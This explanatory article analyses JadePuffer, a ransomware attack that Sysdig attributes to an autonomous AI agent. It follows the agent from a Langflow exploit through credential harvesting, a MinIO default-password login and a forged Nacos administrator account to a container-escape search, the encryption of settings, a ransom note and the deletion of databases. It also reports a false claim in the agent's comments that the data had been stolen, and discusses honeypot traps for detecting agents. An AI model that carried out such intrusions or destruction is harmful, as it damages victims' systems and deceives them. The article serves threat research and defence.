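# JadePuffer: the ransomware attack that Sysdig says was run by an AI agent

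## What happened, and what does a reader need to know first?

JadePuffer is the name that Sysdig, a cloud security company, gave to the operator behind a ransomware attack on a production database in June 2026. Michael Clark, Sysdig's director of threat research, made the case public on 1 July 2026 in *JADEPUFFER* (2026), calling it the first documented ransomware operation that a large language model drove from end to end. An AI agent broke into one server, used it to reach a second, encrypted or deleted data there and left a ransom demand. "Run by an AI agent" describes only the technical work of the attack, because a human had chosen the victim and set up the attacker's own servers, as Clark explained in CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*.

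### Timeline

- 5 May 2025: The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adds a flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications, to its public list of flaws that attackers are already using.
- Late June 2026: JadePuffer enters a Langflow server through that flaw and attacks the production database from it.
- 1 July 2026: Sysdig publishes its first report.
- 3 July 2026: JadePuffer returns to the same Langflow server, which still has the flaw, and brings ENCFORGE, a ransomware program aimed at AI model files.
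- 20 July 2026: Sysdig describes the return visit in a second report, Clark's *JADEPUFFER evolves* (2026).

The late-June date comes from CyberScoop. Clark's report of 1 July gives the time of some steps to the second but never the day. It also mentions a behaviour that recurred in sessions weeks apart, so the database attack was probably not JadePuffer's first visit. The return was probably on 3 July. In Clark's sentence about it, that date could refer to either the first report or the new attack, but the first report is dated 1 July.

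Sysdig sells software that monitors programs running on cloud servers and raises an alarm when their behaviour looks hostile. Its Threat Research Team studies real attacks and publishes its findings, usually with advice that includes the kind of monitoring Sysdig sells. This is normal in the security industry, where vendors do much of the public research, but it matters here because the public account of JadePuffer relies so heavily on Sysdig. CyberScoop and The Hacker News, a security news site, both based their coverage on Sysdig's findings.

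### Ransomware, language models and agents

Ransomware is software that makes a victim's data unusable so that an attacker can demand payment to restore it. The word is also used loosely for an attack that does this. Usually, a program encrypts the data, scrambling it with a secret key that the attacker keeps and the victim must pay to get. Paying can restore the data only if the attacker still has the key. Many gangs also steal a copy of the data first and threaten to publish it, which gives even a victim with good backups a reason to pay.

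A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on a great deal of text to interpret and write language, including computer code. On its own it only produces text, so it can write a command to copy a database, but something else has to run the command.

An AI agent is a program built around a language model, and it works in a loop. The program gives the model a goal and the information gathered so far, and the model writes an action. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the model's input, and requests the next action. Error messages are added too, so the next action can take account of them. During the JadePuffer attack, for instance, the agent requested a listing from a file-storage service in one data format and got it in another. The next code it sent could read the format it had received.

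Attackers have automated their work for decades without AI agents. An ordinary attack script runs a fixed list of steps whatever happens. Clark (2026), in *Understanding Langflow CVE-2026-55255*, describes an attacker of this kind that Sysdig watched on an internet-facing Langflow server between 22 and 25 June 2026. The attacker repeated the same steps in the same order in every wave, and tried about five times to load malware from a server that was not responding. Clark found no evidence of a language model. This slightly supports Sysdig's claim about JadePuffer, because it shows that the same team, looking at the same kind of server in the same month, did not attribute an attack to an AI agent when the behaviour gave no reason to.

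Sysdig uses the term "agentic threat actor" for an attacker whose capability to attack comes from an AI agent. The agent reads the output of each step and goes on to the next without a human decision in between, so someone who prompts a chatbot for help during a break-in does not qualify. Crystal Morin, a strategist at Sysdig, gives this definition in *Four ways AI has fundamentally changed the threat landscape in 2026* (Morin, 2026).

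The name JadePuffer covers the human and the agent together, which makes some of Sysdig's sentences ambiguous. Clark attributes much the same kinds of action to "the LLM", "the agent" and "the operator", sometimes within a line or two. A sentence in which "the operator" fixes a faulty script is therefore not evidence that a person stepped in.

### Langflow and its flaw

Langflow lets people build applications on language models with little programming. The user drags blocks onto a canvas, such as a model or a store of documents, and connects them into a workflow that runs on a server. In March 2026, Sysdig counted more than 145,000 stars (roughly like bookmarks) on Langflow's page at the code-sharing site GitHub.

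Users can also write their own blocks in Python, a common programming language, and the server has a function for checking that code. In versions before 1.3.0, this function did not require a login, and anyone who could reach the server over the internet could use it to run code there. The attacker needed no password and did not have to trick an employee into opening a malicious attachment. The flaw is catalogued as CVE-2025-3248, and The Hacker News gives its severity as 9.8 out of 10.

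When CISA listed the flaw in May 2025, attackers had already used it to take remote control of servers and mine cryptocurrency, Saeed Abbasi of the security firm Qualys said in SC Media's *Critical 9.8 Langflow RCE bug added to CISA vulnerability list*. JadePuffer exploited the same flaw more than a year later, so the agent did not have to discover it.

Langflow servers are attractive targets because they often store credentials for other systems where any code running on the machine can read them. A workflow that calls a commercial language model needs an API key, a long password that identifies the paying customer. One that reads company data needs a database login, and one that uses cloud storage needs cloud credentials. An intruder who can run code on the server may get keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud, along with the addresses and passwords of databases elsewhere in the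 company.

These keys are easy to turn into money. In 2024, Sysdig coined the word "LLMjacking" for using stolen credentials to run language models at someone else's expense, and Morin cites estimates from that time that a victim's bill could reach $46,000 a day. Attackers can use database and cloud logins to get into other machines.

The people who run Langflow are also part of the explanation. In *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), a report on a later Langflow flaw, Sysdig's researchers point out that data science teams set up many of these servers and may not patch them on the same schedule as the rest of a company's systems. Clark adds that teams often put the servers up quickly and without network controls. Attackers first tried to exploit the later flaw about 20 hours after the public advisory. A server that still had CVE-2025-3248 in June 2026 had been open to attack for far longer.

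### MySQL and Nacos

JadePuffer got in through the Langflow server, but its target was a different machine, also reachable from the internet, that ran two programs, MySQL and Nacos.

MySQL is a widely used open-source database that stores information in tables. A company might use it for customer records, orders or user accounts. Its most powerful account is usually called root, and someone logged in as root can normally read, change or delete everything in the database. JadePuffer connected with a working root password.

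Nacos, which is less familiar outside China, is an open-source service that Alibaba developed for companies that split a large application into many small programs, each with its own job. These programs have to find one another on the network, and they need settings such as the address of their database. Nacos stores both kinds of information in one place. A payment program, for example, can look up the customer program's current address in Nacos instead of relying on a fixed address that goes out of date.

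If Nacos's records disappear, the small programs may therefore lack the settings they need to start or reach each other, even if the programs themselves are intact. On the machine that JadePuffer attacked, Nacos kept its records in the MySQL database, so an intruder with the root password could rewrite or erase them without logging in to Nacos.

### What Sysdig saw and what it inferred

Sysdig's main evidence is the code it captured during the attack. JadePuffer sent payloads, which are pieces of code for a compromised machine to run, and Clark counts more than 600 distinct ones. They all went through the flaw in Langflow, and Sysdig captured them at that server. JadePuffer also used the server as its base for attacking the database, so Sysdig could read the code for the second half of the operation there too, including the programmer's comments.

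This gives a detailed view of the attack, but only from one end. Clark does not describe any examination of the database server itself, so what happened there has to be inferred from the payloads and the responses that Sysdig could see. From those responses, Clark can time a failed login and the successful one that followed, and can tell that one attempt to delete a database failed before the agent sent a corrected version. Other details have less support. Clark states as fact that 1,342 Nacos settings were encrypted, but in the published code that figure appears only in the attacker's revised ransom note.

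The recording doesn't show how JadePuffer obtained the root password, and Clark calls the password's origin unknown. CyberScoop infers that a person got it in an earlier break-in, which is plausible, but nobody observed that. One payload contains a comment that the attacker had already copied the data to another server, but Clark found no evidence of a copy. Sysdig also couldn't see the instructions that the human gave the agent. It inferred from the payloads' style, speed and content that a language model wrote them.

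It is also unclear how Sysdig came to be recording this server. It was most likely a honeypot, a decoy that researchers leave open to attack so that they can watch what intruders do. Neither of Clark's two JadePuffer reports describes it as one, so this is an inference, but several details support it. Clark writes that a file of stolen credentials landed "inside the jail", a normal term for a sealed-off environment that would be odd for a customer's server. Clark also lists the agent's reaction to "planted natural-language context" among the signs of a language model, which implies that somebody had deliberately placed text for an intruder to find.

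Such text is a known trap for AI agents. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) describe a decoy server they ran at Palisade Research, an AI safety group. They placed instructions on it that a language model might follow but a simple script would ignore. They used these instructions and the timing of the attackers' responses to tell the two apart. In about three months, they recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and identified eight possible AI agents.

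Sysdig had the means to do something similar. In March 2026 its researchers set up "a fleet of honeypot nodes" running vulnerable copies of Langflow on several cloud providers, to study attacks on the newly public flaw. The attacker's return in July is also consistent with a honeypot. Two days after Sysdig made the break-in public, the same server was online with the same flaw. A real owner who knew of the attack would have had good reason to fix it, while a researcher hoping the attacker would return would have left it in place.

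If the inference is right, the credentials that JadePuffer found on the Langflow server were probably bait, and their theft harmed nobody. The two machines would also have had different owners, because Clark consistently describes the database as a victim's production system. The published code partly supports that description, because Sysdig has blacked out parts of the database names and of the ransom note, presumably to protect a real organisation. Sysdig has not named that organisation, and neither of Clark's reports includes an account from it. The Hacker News asked Sysdig how far the campaign extended and how confident it was in the attribution, but had received no answer when it published its article on the July attack.

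## How did the attacker get from the first server to the production database?

On the Langflow server, the agent looked for passwords and keys and set the server to signal the attacker at regular intervals. From there, it logged in to the production database and attacked Nacos, the settings service on the same machine as the database. Clark describes the steps in order but gives exact times for only part of the Nacos attack.

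For each payload, the agent wrote a short Python program, encoded it in Base64 (a standard way of writing any data as plain text), and submitted it to the Langflow server through the flaw in Langflow's code-checking function. Base64 doesn't use a secret key, so Sysdig could decode the payloads into readable Python.

### Getting into the Langflow server

GCVE (2025), a public database of software flaws, published its record of the Langflow flaw on 7 April 2025. The record credits Naveen Sunkavally of the security company Horizon3.ai. Langflow's developers released a fix the same month, according to The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation*.

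According to CISA's assessment in the GCVE record, attackers can automate the exploit and use it to take total control of the affected software. The attacker therefore did not need an AI agent to get in. The security company TrendAI ran decoy Langflow servers from May 2025 to July 2026 and recorded 1,180 attempts to exploit the same function, or about 80 a month. It linked this data to LF3, a framework for loading malware onto compromised machines.

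### Searching for secrets

The agent began by collecting basic facts about the machine: the account its code was running under, the operating system version, the machine's name, its network connections and the programs running on it. This showed the agent what it was allowed to do there and which networks it might be able to reach. It didn't need to exploit another vulnerability, because ordinary programs can usually read all of this information.

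It also searched for several kinds of secrets in parallel. Developers often keep API keys out of a program's code by putting them in environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to the program when it starts.

The agent searched for keys to OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Gemini and other AI services, and for cloud credentials for Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. It also looked for database logins, configuration files, cryptocurrency wallets and seed phrases, which are lists of words that anyone can use to restore a wallet and spend its contents. Clark does not list what the agent found in this search.

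The Chinese cloud providers are weak evidence about who the attacker was, even though the eventual target ran Alibaba's Nacos. A language model listing the world's major cloud companies may well include the Chinese ones without being told to. CyberScoop reports that JadePuffer's origins are unknown and that Sysdig found no overlap with any established ransomware group or state.

CyberScoop mentioned the AI keys alongside a statement that the attack had used multiple models, which could suggest that the agent ran on the services those keys were for. Clark later told the news site TechCrunch that the keys were just part of what the agent stole, according to Сизов (2026), in *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини*, a Ukrainian account of TechCrunch's reporting.

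Next, the agent copied Langflow's own PostgreSQL database, which held stored credentials, API keys and user records. This database was separate from the MySQL database that JadePuffer later attacked. The agent wrote the contents to files on the server, read the files and then deleted them. Clark doesn't explain how the agent logged in to the database, but Langflow has to log in to save or load data, and an intruder running code as Langflow can normally use the same login.

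### Breaking into the file store

The agent then scanned the internal network for other services. It tried default usernames and passwords on databases, file stores, service directories and secret stores (programs that hold passwords for other programs). Owners sometimes leave these defaults in place on an internal network because they assume no outsider can connect to it.

One service responded, a file store running MinIO. MinIO is a program that companies install on their own machines to store files such as backups, application data and AI models. It uses the same protocol as Amazon's S3 storage service, so software written for S3 also works with MinIO.

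The agent started with a status check that required no login, then requested administrative information. It then logged in with MinIO's default password and listed the buckets, the top-level folders where MinIO keeps files. There were buckets for application data, backups, machine-learning files and Terraform, a tool that builds cloud infrastructure from a written description. Terraform keeps a record of everything it has built, which can contain readable passwords. The agent prioritized the Terraform bucket and another that held internal settings. From the settings bucket it fetched two files whose names suggested they contained credentials, and one of them contained a pair of access keys.

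Clark writes that MinIO rarely features in attacks. On the *Microsoft Threat Intelligence* podcast in August 2026, Clark admitted to not having known it well at the time, and used it to illustrate how a language model helps an attacker. A person has to stop and read about an unfamiliar service, while a model may already know about it from training. The point is reasonable, but the knowledge involved was basic. MinIO's usual addresses, protocol and default password are all in public documentation, and the author of an ordinary script could have included them. The model's advantage is that nobody has to predict which of hundreds of such products an intruder will find.

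The published code connects to the MinIO file store through the address a machine uses to reach itself, so MinIO was probably running on the Langflow server. The agent scanned the internal network, but Clark's account doesn't show it getting into another company machine that way. If the Langflow server was a decoy, the file store was probably part of the decoy. The agent's choices are still good evidence of how it searches, but the ease of the break-in doesn't show how often real companies leave MinIO on its default password.

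It is also unclear whether the agent ever used the credentials it stole. Clark concludes that it "harvested and reused credentials", but no login in the report clearly depends on a credential taken from the Langflow server. The MinIO login used a factory password, and the production database password came from somewhere else.

### Setting up a signal

In the last step Clark lists on the Langflow server, the attacker set up a scheduled task that made the machine contact the attacker's server every 30 minutes. Clark classes this as persistence, the security term for keeping access to a compromised machine.

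In the form that Clark published, the task only requests a page from the attacker's server and ignores the reply. The attacker could learn from these requests that the machine was still online and able to make outgoing connections, but the task could not fetch new instructions or restore access after the owner had patched Langflow. The requests also depended on the machine being free to connect to any address on the internet.

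### Logging in to the production database

The agent got into the production database by connecting over the internet to MySQL on the target machine and logging in as root. Nothing it is known to have taken from the Langflow server gave it this access. Sysdig's recording doesn't show where the password came from, although the news site Silicon Canals reports that a human supplied it.

The password was enough because the owner had set up the MySQL server to accept connections from the internet and to let the root account log in from an outside address. Neither is usually necessary. In a typical company, only the programs that use a database need to connect to it, and an administrator can restrict a MySQL account to particular addresses so that the correct password fails from anywhere else.

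Clark describes the step from the first server to the database server as lateral movement, which means going from one compromised machine to others that can be reached from it. Intruders usually do this because the second machine is behind a firewall and only machines on the same network can connect to it. But this database server, which Clark said on the podcast belonged to a third party, was open to the internet. With its address and password, the attacker could have logged in from almost any computer.

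Working from the Langflow server probably helped hide the attacker. The database's logs would show the connection coming from that server, so an investigator who started with those logs would find another compromised machine before finding anything that belonged to the attacker.

### Three routes into Nacos

As root, the agent could already read and change everything that Nacos kept in MySQL. It attacked Nacos anyway, and Clark writes that it tried several methods at once: a known login bypass, a forged access token and a new administrator account.

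The bypass, CVE-2021-29441, dates from 2021. Companies often run several copies of Nacos that exchange data, and older versions let requests from other copies skip the login check. Nacos recognised these requests by a label the sender wrote into them, so an outsider could add the same label and skip the check too. Clark lists this flaw and its variants among the methods the agent used, but does not say whether the attempt worked.

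Forging a token would have let the agent pose as a logged-in user. When a user logs in, Nacos issues a token, a piece of text that contains the username and an expiry time. The user's program sends the token with each later request, so the user doesn't have to enter the password again. To prevent forgery, Nacos adds a signature computed from the text and a secret key, which nobody can feasibly produce without the key. When a token comes back, Nacos recomputes the signature and checks that it matches.

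The protection fails if an outsider knows the key, because they can then create and correctly sign a token for any user, including an administrator. Nacos used to come with a default signing key that has been public since 2020, and Clark writes that many installations still use it.

The agent tried to forge a token, but the result was "custom secret in use", meaning that the server's owner had replaced the default signing key, and the agent gave up on tokens. Clark's summary at the end of the same report still lists "an unchanged default signing key" among the old weaknesses behind the attack. This is almost certainly wrong, because the detailed account gives both the response and the agent's reaction to it.

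The name of one database that the agent later marked for deletion includes "nacos-2.3.2", which looks like a Nacos version number. By version 2.3.2, the developers of Nacos had fixed the 2021 bypass and removed the default key, so whoever installed the program had to set a new one. If the server was running that version, the bypass probably failed too.

The agent succeeded by writing an administrator account directly into the database. Nacos keeps its users and their roles in MySQL tables, and the agent used its root login to add a user with the administrator role. Nacos stores each password as a hash, the result of a one-way calculation, and checks the password entered at login against that hash. The agent therefore had to calculate a valid hash for the password it had chosen.

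The agent's first attempt to add an account probably stored a blank password hash, and the login failed. The agent then replaced the account with a working one and logged in 54 seconds after adding the first. It also tried Nacos's default username and password, but Sysdig doesn't report whether they worked.

The takeover of Nacos succeeded because the attacker had the database's root password, not because of a flaw in Nacos. Anyone with root access to the database can edit the user table, and Nacos accepts the accounts in it. The two older Nacos weaknesses may have contributed nothing.

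The agent may not have gained much from the account either. A Nacos administrator can view and change settings through the program's web pages, but the agent could already do this through MySQL. Clark describes no later use of the account, and the payloads that encrypted the settings and deleted databases sent their commands directly to MySQL. But Clark calls the account a backdoor, and it might have let the attacker keep access to Nacos if the owner had changed the root password.

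The attacker tried routes it did not need, which fits Clark's comment on the podcast that language models are "noisy" because they readily try every method they can, including wrong ones. A careful human intruder with root access might have left the Nacos login alone, because each failed attempt risks detection.

### Looking for a way out of the database

The agent also spent about eight minutes looking for a way from the database to the machine it ran on. MySQL's root account is not an account on that machine. Many companies also run their databases in containers, which isolate programs that share a machine, so a program in one can normally access only its own files. An intruder who breaks out of a container may be able to control the whole machine and everything else that runs on it.

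The agent could not run ordinary commands on the database server, so it used MySQL's functions for reading and writing files. It tested these by writing a small file and trying to read it back. It then tried to read system files that can show whether a program is running in a container and which parts of the machine's disk are visible from inside.

It also looked for the Docker socket. Docker is a widely used program for running containers, and it receives instructions through the socket. In the July report, Clark explains that attackers look for the socket because any process that can write to it can have Docker create a new container with full privileges and the machine's entire disk attached, which amounts to control of the machine. Owners sometimes make the socket available inside a container so that a program there can manage other containers.

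Further payloads checked file permissions and looked for user-defined functions, which are add-ons to MySQL. An attacker who can install one may be able to run operating system commands through it.

Clark reports no breakout and does not give results for the individual checks. The report does not establish that MySQL was in a container, which the search was partly meant to find out. At most, the evidence supports that the agent looked for a way out and continued without one.

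At the end, the agent deleted a test table and wrote another small file to mark the cleanup as finished. The published code does not delete the test file from the beginning of the search, so if both files reached the disk, they were still there after the cleanup.

Crystal Morin said on the podcast with Clark that attacking and destroying the production database took about 30 minutes. If that includes the search for a way out, the agent spent roughly a quarter of its time on a search that had no visible effect on the outcome.

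### How old the weaknesses were

Clark writes that "none of the individual techniques were novel or sophisticated", and the sequence supports this. Morin made the same point on the podcast, describing one flaw as a year old and another as about five years old, and mentioning default passwords.

Only the software flaws have publication dates from which to calculate an age. Clark doesn't report when the owners chose to leave a password unchanged or a database port open. These are all familiar mistakes, however, and the login to the production database depended on one of them. Ages in the table are as of late June 2026.

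| Stage | Weakness | Age | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to the Langflow server | Unpatched flaw, CVE-2025-3248 | Nearly 15 months | Worked |
| Search for secrets | Keys and passwords within reach of an internet-facing program | No date; a setup choice | Findings not reported |
| Copy of Langflow's own database | Probably a login that any code running as Langflow could use | No date; a setup choice | Credentials, API keys and user records |
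| Entry to the MinIO file store | Unchanged factory password | No date reported | Worked; yielded a pair of access keys |
| Signal every 30 minutes | Unrestricted outgoing connections | No date; a setup choice | Task installed |
| Login to the production database | Root account open to the internet; password of unknown origin | No date; a setup choice | Worked |
| Nacos login bypass | CVE-2021-29441 and variants | About 5 years | Not reported |
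| Forged Nacos token | Publicly known default signing key | About 6 years | Failed; the owner had changed the key |
| New Nacos administrator | Root access to the table of Nacos users | No separate flaw; followed from the root login | Worked on the second attempt |
| Search for a way out of the database | Possible access to system files, the Docker socket or MySQL add-ons | No specific flaw | No breakout reported |

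## What was done to the data, and could the victim have recovered it?

After it stopped looking for a way out of the database, the agent encrypted the company's Nacos settings, left a ransom demand and began deleting whole databases. Clark concludes that the victim could not have recovered the settings even by paying. That is probably right in practice, but the published code shows that copies of the key may have survived in several places. The agent appears to have deleted the customer databases without encrypting them, so no key could restore them.

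### Encryption, a ransom note and deletion

Nacos kept its settings in one database table and their earlier versions in another. The agent made a new table with an encrypted copy of each setting, then deleted both original tables. It used MySQL's built-in AES encryption function, so it didn't have to install a ransomware program on the server. AES is a standard method that uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt data.

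In the new table, the names of the settings were still readable and only their contents were encrypted. The table also omitted the original's other columns, so even the correct key would not have restored the records completely. The history table was also lost. An administrator could otherwise have copied the last good version of each setting from it.

The ransom note was another table, README_RANSOM, containing a message, a Bitcoin address and a Proton Mail address. Criminals who extort database owners often leave their demands in a table because an administrator who opens the damaged database will see it. Clark lists table names used in earlier MySQL campaigns, including WARNING and PLEASE_READ_ME, but README_RANSOM matches none of them. Searches for the email address in threat databases and victim forums found nothing. The published message gives no price or deadline. Two minutes after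 writing the note, the agent wrote it again, adding the figure of 1,342 settings.

The agent wrote in the note that it had also encrypted customer data and personal information, but the published code encrypts only the Nacos settings. Clark describes the agent deleting the other data, first individual rows and then whole databases. The names on its list of targets refer to customers, users, invitations and points, and one is "cms", the usual abbreviation for the content management system behind a website. The agent added one more database, commenting that it was the largest.

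One attempt to delete a database failed because a table in another database referred to its records, and MySQL normally blocks deletions that would break such references. The agent's next payload turned this check off, repeated the deletion and turned the check back on. But the command, in the form Clark published, changes the check only for connections opened afterwards. Unless the agent reconnected, the second attempt may have failed too. Clark does not give the server's response.

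### The claim of a stolen copy

An extortionist who deletes a database can sell the data back only if they kept a copy. The agent wrote in a code comment that its targets were "high-ROI" (high return on investment) and that the data was already backed up to another server.

Clark found no evidence of a backup, and the server's address appears nowhere else in the captured payloads. In the later report on the July attack, Clark again writes that there was no evidence of data theft in the first campaign. Clark did tell CyberScoop that the equipment the human had set up included a staging server "used for the stolen data", but this probably describes what the server was meant for.

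If the human did set up that server, the agent may have taken the address from its instructions and assumed that somebody had already copied the data. Or it may have made up the whole comment. Sysdig's recording from the Langflow server is fairly good evidence that the agent copied nothing during the attack, but weak evidence about anything before it, because somebody with the root password could have used another machine to copy the database days earlier. The owner's network logs would be better evidence, since copying several databases would probably show up as a large outgoing transfer.

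The agent may have deleted the settings it had just encrypted. It put the encrypted table in a database called "nacos", and its list of targets includes a database called "nacos-2.3.2". Sysdig published only part of the list, so it is unclear whether "nacos" was also on it.

### How strong the encryption was

The code made the key from two version 4 UUIDs, a standard type of random identifier. Each UUID has 128 bits, but 6 are fixed to mark the format, which leaves 122 random bits, or 244 for the pair. The code then converted the pair to Base64 and passed the resulting 44 characters to MySQL as the key.

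According to the ransom note, the data was encrypted with AES-256, which uses a 256-bit key. The default in MySQL's *Block Encryption Mode Configuration* is AES-128, which uses a 128-bit key, in ECB mode. Clark also points out this mismatch. MySQL recommends switching to a 256-bit key in CBC mode, but CBC needs an extra input called an initialization vector, which the published code doesn't supply. If the encryption worked, the server was therefore using a mode that doesn't need this input, most likely the default.

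With the default setting, MySQL has to reduce the 44 characters to 16 bytes. According to its source code documentation, MySQL goes through the key 16 bytes at a time and combines the pieces with XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. The 44 characters make two pieces of 16 and one of 12, so each of the first 12 bytes of the final key combines three characters, and each of the last four combines two.

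This makes the key weaker than 128 random bits. Computers store each Base64 character as eight bits, the first of which is always 0, and combining zeros with XOR gives another zero. One bit in each of the 16 bytes is therefore known, leaving at most 16 × 7 = 112 unknown bits. The key's effective strength is about 110 bits, because Base64 uses only half of the available 7-bit codes and some combinations are more common than others.

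Guessing the key is still hopeless. There are about 1.3 × 10³³ possibilities at 110 bits. A million computers, each testing a trillion keys a second, would take about 40 million years to try them all, and about half that, on average, to find the right one.

The known weakness of ECB mode would not have helped much either. ECB encrypts each 16-byte block separately with the same key, so identical blocks of text produce identical encrypted blocks. For example, the victim could have seen that two settings began with the same words, but could not have read the rest or worked out the key.

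Anyone with the key can reverse AES encryption, so whether the encrypted settings were lost for good depends on who still had the key. WatchGuard's *Ransomware* entry on JadePuffer is wrong to attribute the permanent loss to the algorithm itself. The entry also classes the attack as a wiper, a term for malware that destroys data, which fits the deleted databases.

### Where the key may have survived

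Clark writes that the code printed the key once but never saved or transmitted it, and that payment therefore could not help. The Next Web's *Researchers say an AI agent just ran a ransomware attack* (2026) likewise reported that there was no key to hand over. ZeroFox, a threat intelligence company, is slightly more cautious in *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats*, calling it "almost certainly impossible" for the attacker to provide a working key. The published code supports only the narrower claim that it contains no command to write the key to a file or send it to the attacker's server.

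But the agent's payloads printed their results. When the agent opened the file of access keys in MinIO, for example, the payload printed the contents, and Clark writes that JadePuffer's terminal displayed them. The agent probably received the encryption key in the same way.

The key would then have become part of the session's text. Many agent programs save this text, and companies that run language models for customers often keep it for a time. An operator with a saved session could have found the key there and sold it to the victim. Nobody outside the operation knows whether such a record existed.

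Sysdig may have captured the key. It recorded some of the responses the agent received, and if these include the output of the encryption payload, they contain the key. Clark doesn't discuss this in either report. The unqualified statement that the settings are unrecoverable suggests that Sysdig didn't have the output, or that nobody checked.

The key also reached the victim's own server, because MySQL did the encryption and the agent had to send it the key. The published code puts the key inside the command that created the encrypted table. Clark's statement that the code never transmitted the key is therefore true only in the sense that the code never sent it to the attacker.

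MySQL's reference manual warns that keys passed to its encryption functions are sent as readable text unless the connection is encrypted, and that they can appear in MySQL logs. The published code doesn't request an encrypted connection, so a recording of the network traffic might also contain the key.

MySQL may have logged the key, depending on the owner's settings. The general query log records every command in full, but it is off by default. The binary log, which MySQL uses to copy changes to other servers, is on by default in recent versions, but it normally records the changed rows and not the command that changed them. An intruder with root access could have removed logs, although nothing in the published code does so. On default settings, the victim probably would not have found the key in the logs, but they were worth checking.

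### Recovering the data without the key

With a backup from before the attack, the victim could have restored both the encrypted data and the deleted databases without the key. Securonix, a security monitoring company, advises organisations to treat protected backups and tested restoration as the practical way to recover from this attack. Nothing public shows whether the victim had a backup. If it did, and the binary log was intact, an administrator could also have used the log to replay the changes made between the backup and the attack.

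Some settings may have survived on other machines. The standard Nacos client saves a local copy of the settings a program fetches, so the program can still use them when Nacos is unavailable. An administrator could have collected these copies machine by machine.

The owner of a database can sometimes recover deleted tables from the disk, because deletion usually frees the space without overwriting it at once. The owner would have to stop the server quickly, and might still recover only part of the data. Sysdig does not report whether the victim tried any of these methods.

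### The Bitcoin address

Even if the operator had kept the key, a payment might have gone to somebody else. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example address used throughout Bitcoin's developer documentation, but it also belongs to a live wallet. Clark counts 737 confirmed transactions and about 46 bitcoin received in total. The wallet's owner moved every deposit out immediately, and the balance is zero. Clark doesn't link any of the payments to JadePuffer.

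Clark says the model may have reproduced the address from its training data, in which case the wallet belongs to an outsider who collects whatever people send there. Or the operator may have given the agent a real wallet address that happens to match the example. Clark does not have the agent's instructions, so does not choose between these explanations.

The first explanation is much more likely because it requires only that a model with no wallet address to put in the note used a familiar example. The second would require JadePuffer's operator to control one of the best-known addresses in Bitcoin, or to work with the person who does. An address of this type encodes a 160-bit number, so two people will not arrive at the same one by chance.

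The ransom note Clark published from the July attack has the same email address as the earlier note, which suggests that the operator supplied the address and the model didn't make it up. The July note has no Bitcoin address. Crystal Morin, who appeared with Clark on the Microsoft podcast, said that both notes contained the same wallet, which would suggest that the operator really used it, but she may have confused the wallet with the email address.

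### Extortion without a key

Ransomware gangs need victims to believe that paying will get their data back. ZeroFox makes this point about established groups such as Qilin, Akira and LockBit, which earn much of their money from negotiated ransoms. A gang that can't return the data may still collect from a victim who doesn't know this, but the next victim will be harder to persuade. Negotiators commonly ask an attacker to decrypt a small sample before the victim pays. JadePuffer's victim could have sent one encrypted setting and asked for its contents.

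Ransomware run by people can also lose the key. Computer Weekly's *Broken decryptor leaves Sicarii ransomware victims adrift* describes ransomware that criminals began advertising to partners in December 2025. Each time it runs, it creates a new pair of keys, one for encrypting and one for decrypting, then discards the decryption key. Halcyon, the security company that found the flaw, advised victims not to pay. It had moderate confidence that the developers had used AI tools, which could have contributed to the error.

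Poor key handling can also help victims. ZeroFox cites another group, FunkSec, whose carelessness allowed the security company Avast to release a free decryption tool. JadePuffer had fixed its key handling by July, when it brought a program designed to let the operator recover the key.

Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026), an opinion article, suggests that the missing key was deliberate. It argues that an operator careless enough to forget about getting paid would also have been careless about the break-in, but the rest of the attack was precise. Testing a break-in takes few resources and is fairly safe, while a wallet, a monitored inbox and a stored key can all help investigators find the criminal. A careful operator might therefore rehearse the break-in first and use a famous Bitcoin address as a convincing placeholder. The article compares the case with NotPetya, a 2017 attack that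 looked like ransomware but irreversibly destroyed data, and that investigators attributed to a state.

The article's argument is weakest where it claims that the rest of the attack was precise. The agent probably stored a blank password hash, got the type of encryption wrong in its note and claimed to have encrypted data that it was deleting. A model improvising without clear instructions could easily make these mistakes and lose the key as well. The article also calls the Bitcoin wallet "permanently empty", although about 46 bitcoin have passed through it.

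The operator's return with better key handling fits the idea of a rehearsal, but it fits a correction just as well, since Sysdig had publicly described the missing key on 1 July. The article itself describes the evidence as suggestive but not proof.

A cyber insurance policy may cover both the ransom and the cost of restoring systems, and an insurer may pay the ransom to reduce the restoration cost. If the attacker has no decryption key, the ransom only adds to the loss, and the size of the claim depends mainly on the victim's backups and how long the business is out of action. The attacker's motive could also affect a claim, because many policies exclude acts of war, and some insurers refused NotPetya claims on that ground. Sysdig has found no link between JadePuffer and a state.

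## How did Sysdig conclude that an AI model was running the attack?

Sysdig had to use the payloads, their timing and some of the responses to infer what was writing the attacker's code. Clark gives four lines of evidence that it was a language model. The strength of each depends on which alternative it is weighed against, and there are three explanations to compare.

The attacker may have used a fixed script written before the attack. Such a script can include branches, like a second password to try if the first fails, and a language model may have written it. Or a person may have worked with an AI assistant, reading the result of each program the model wrote and approving the next step. Or an agent may have worked alone, as Sysdig claims, with no human decisions between steps.

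In *AI agent at the wheel*, a report on a database theft that Sysdig recorded in May, Clark (2026) concedes that well-made scripts, like AI agents, are fast and can do several things at once. Clark proposes checking whether somebody wrote the code before the session or a model composed it during the attack. This test can rule out a fixed script, but it can't distinguish a supervised assistant from an unattended agent, because both compose code as they go.

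### Comments in the code

The JadePuffer payloads were full of plain-English comments. Clark argues that people rarely annotate a short program they will run once and throw away, while language models do it by default. The best-known comment called some databases "high-ROI".

Clark says the comments explain why the agent took each action, but the ten or so published excerpts only partly fit this description. Most of their comments just label the next command, for instance as creating a user or deleting a table. Only two remarks give a reason for a choice: the one about return on investment, and a message printed during the deletions that one database was the largest. The hundreds of unpublished payloads may contain more such remarks.

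The comments are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but they don't show when. Someone could have had a model write a commented script the week before the attack. The code names the victim's databases, so its author must have known what was on the server. But the attacker already had a root password, whose origin is unknown, and whoever obtained it may have listed the databases at the same time. The comments also don't show whether the model was working alone, since an assistant working for a person would have written the same ones.

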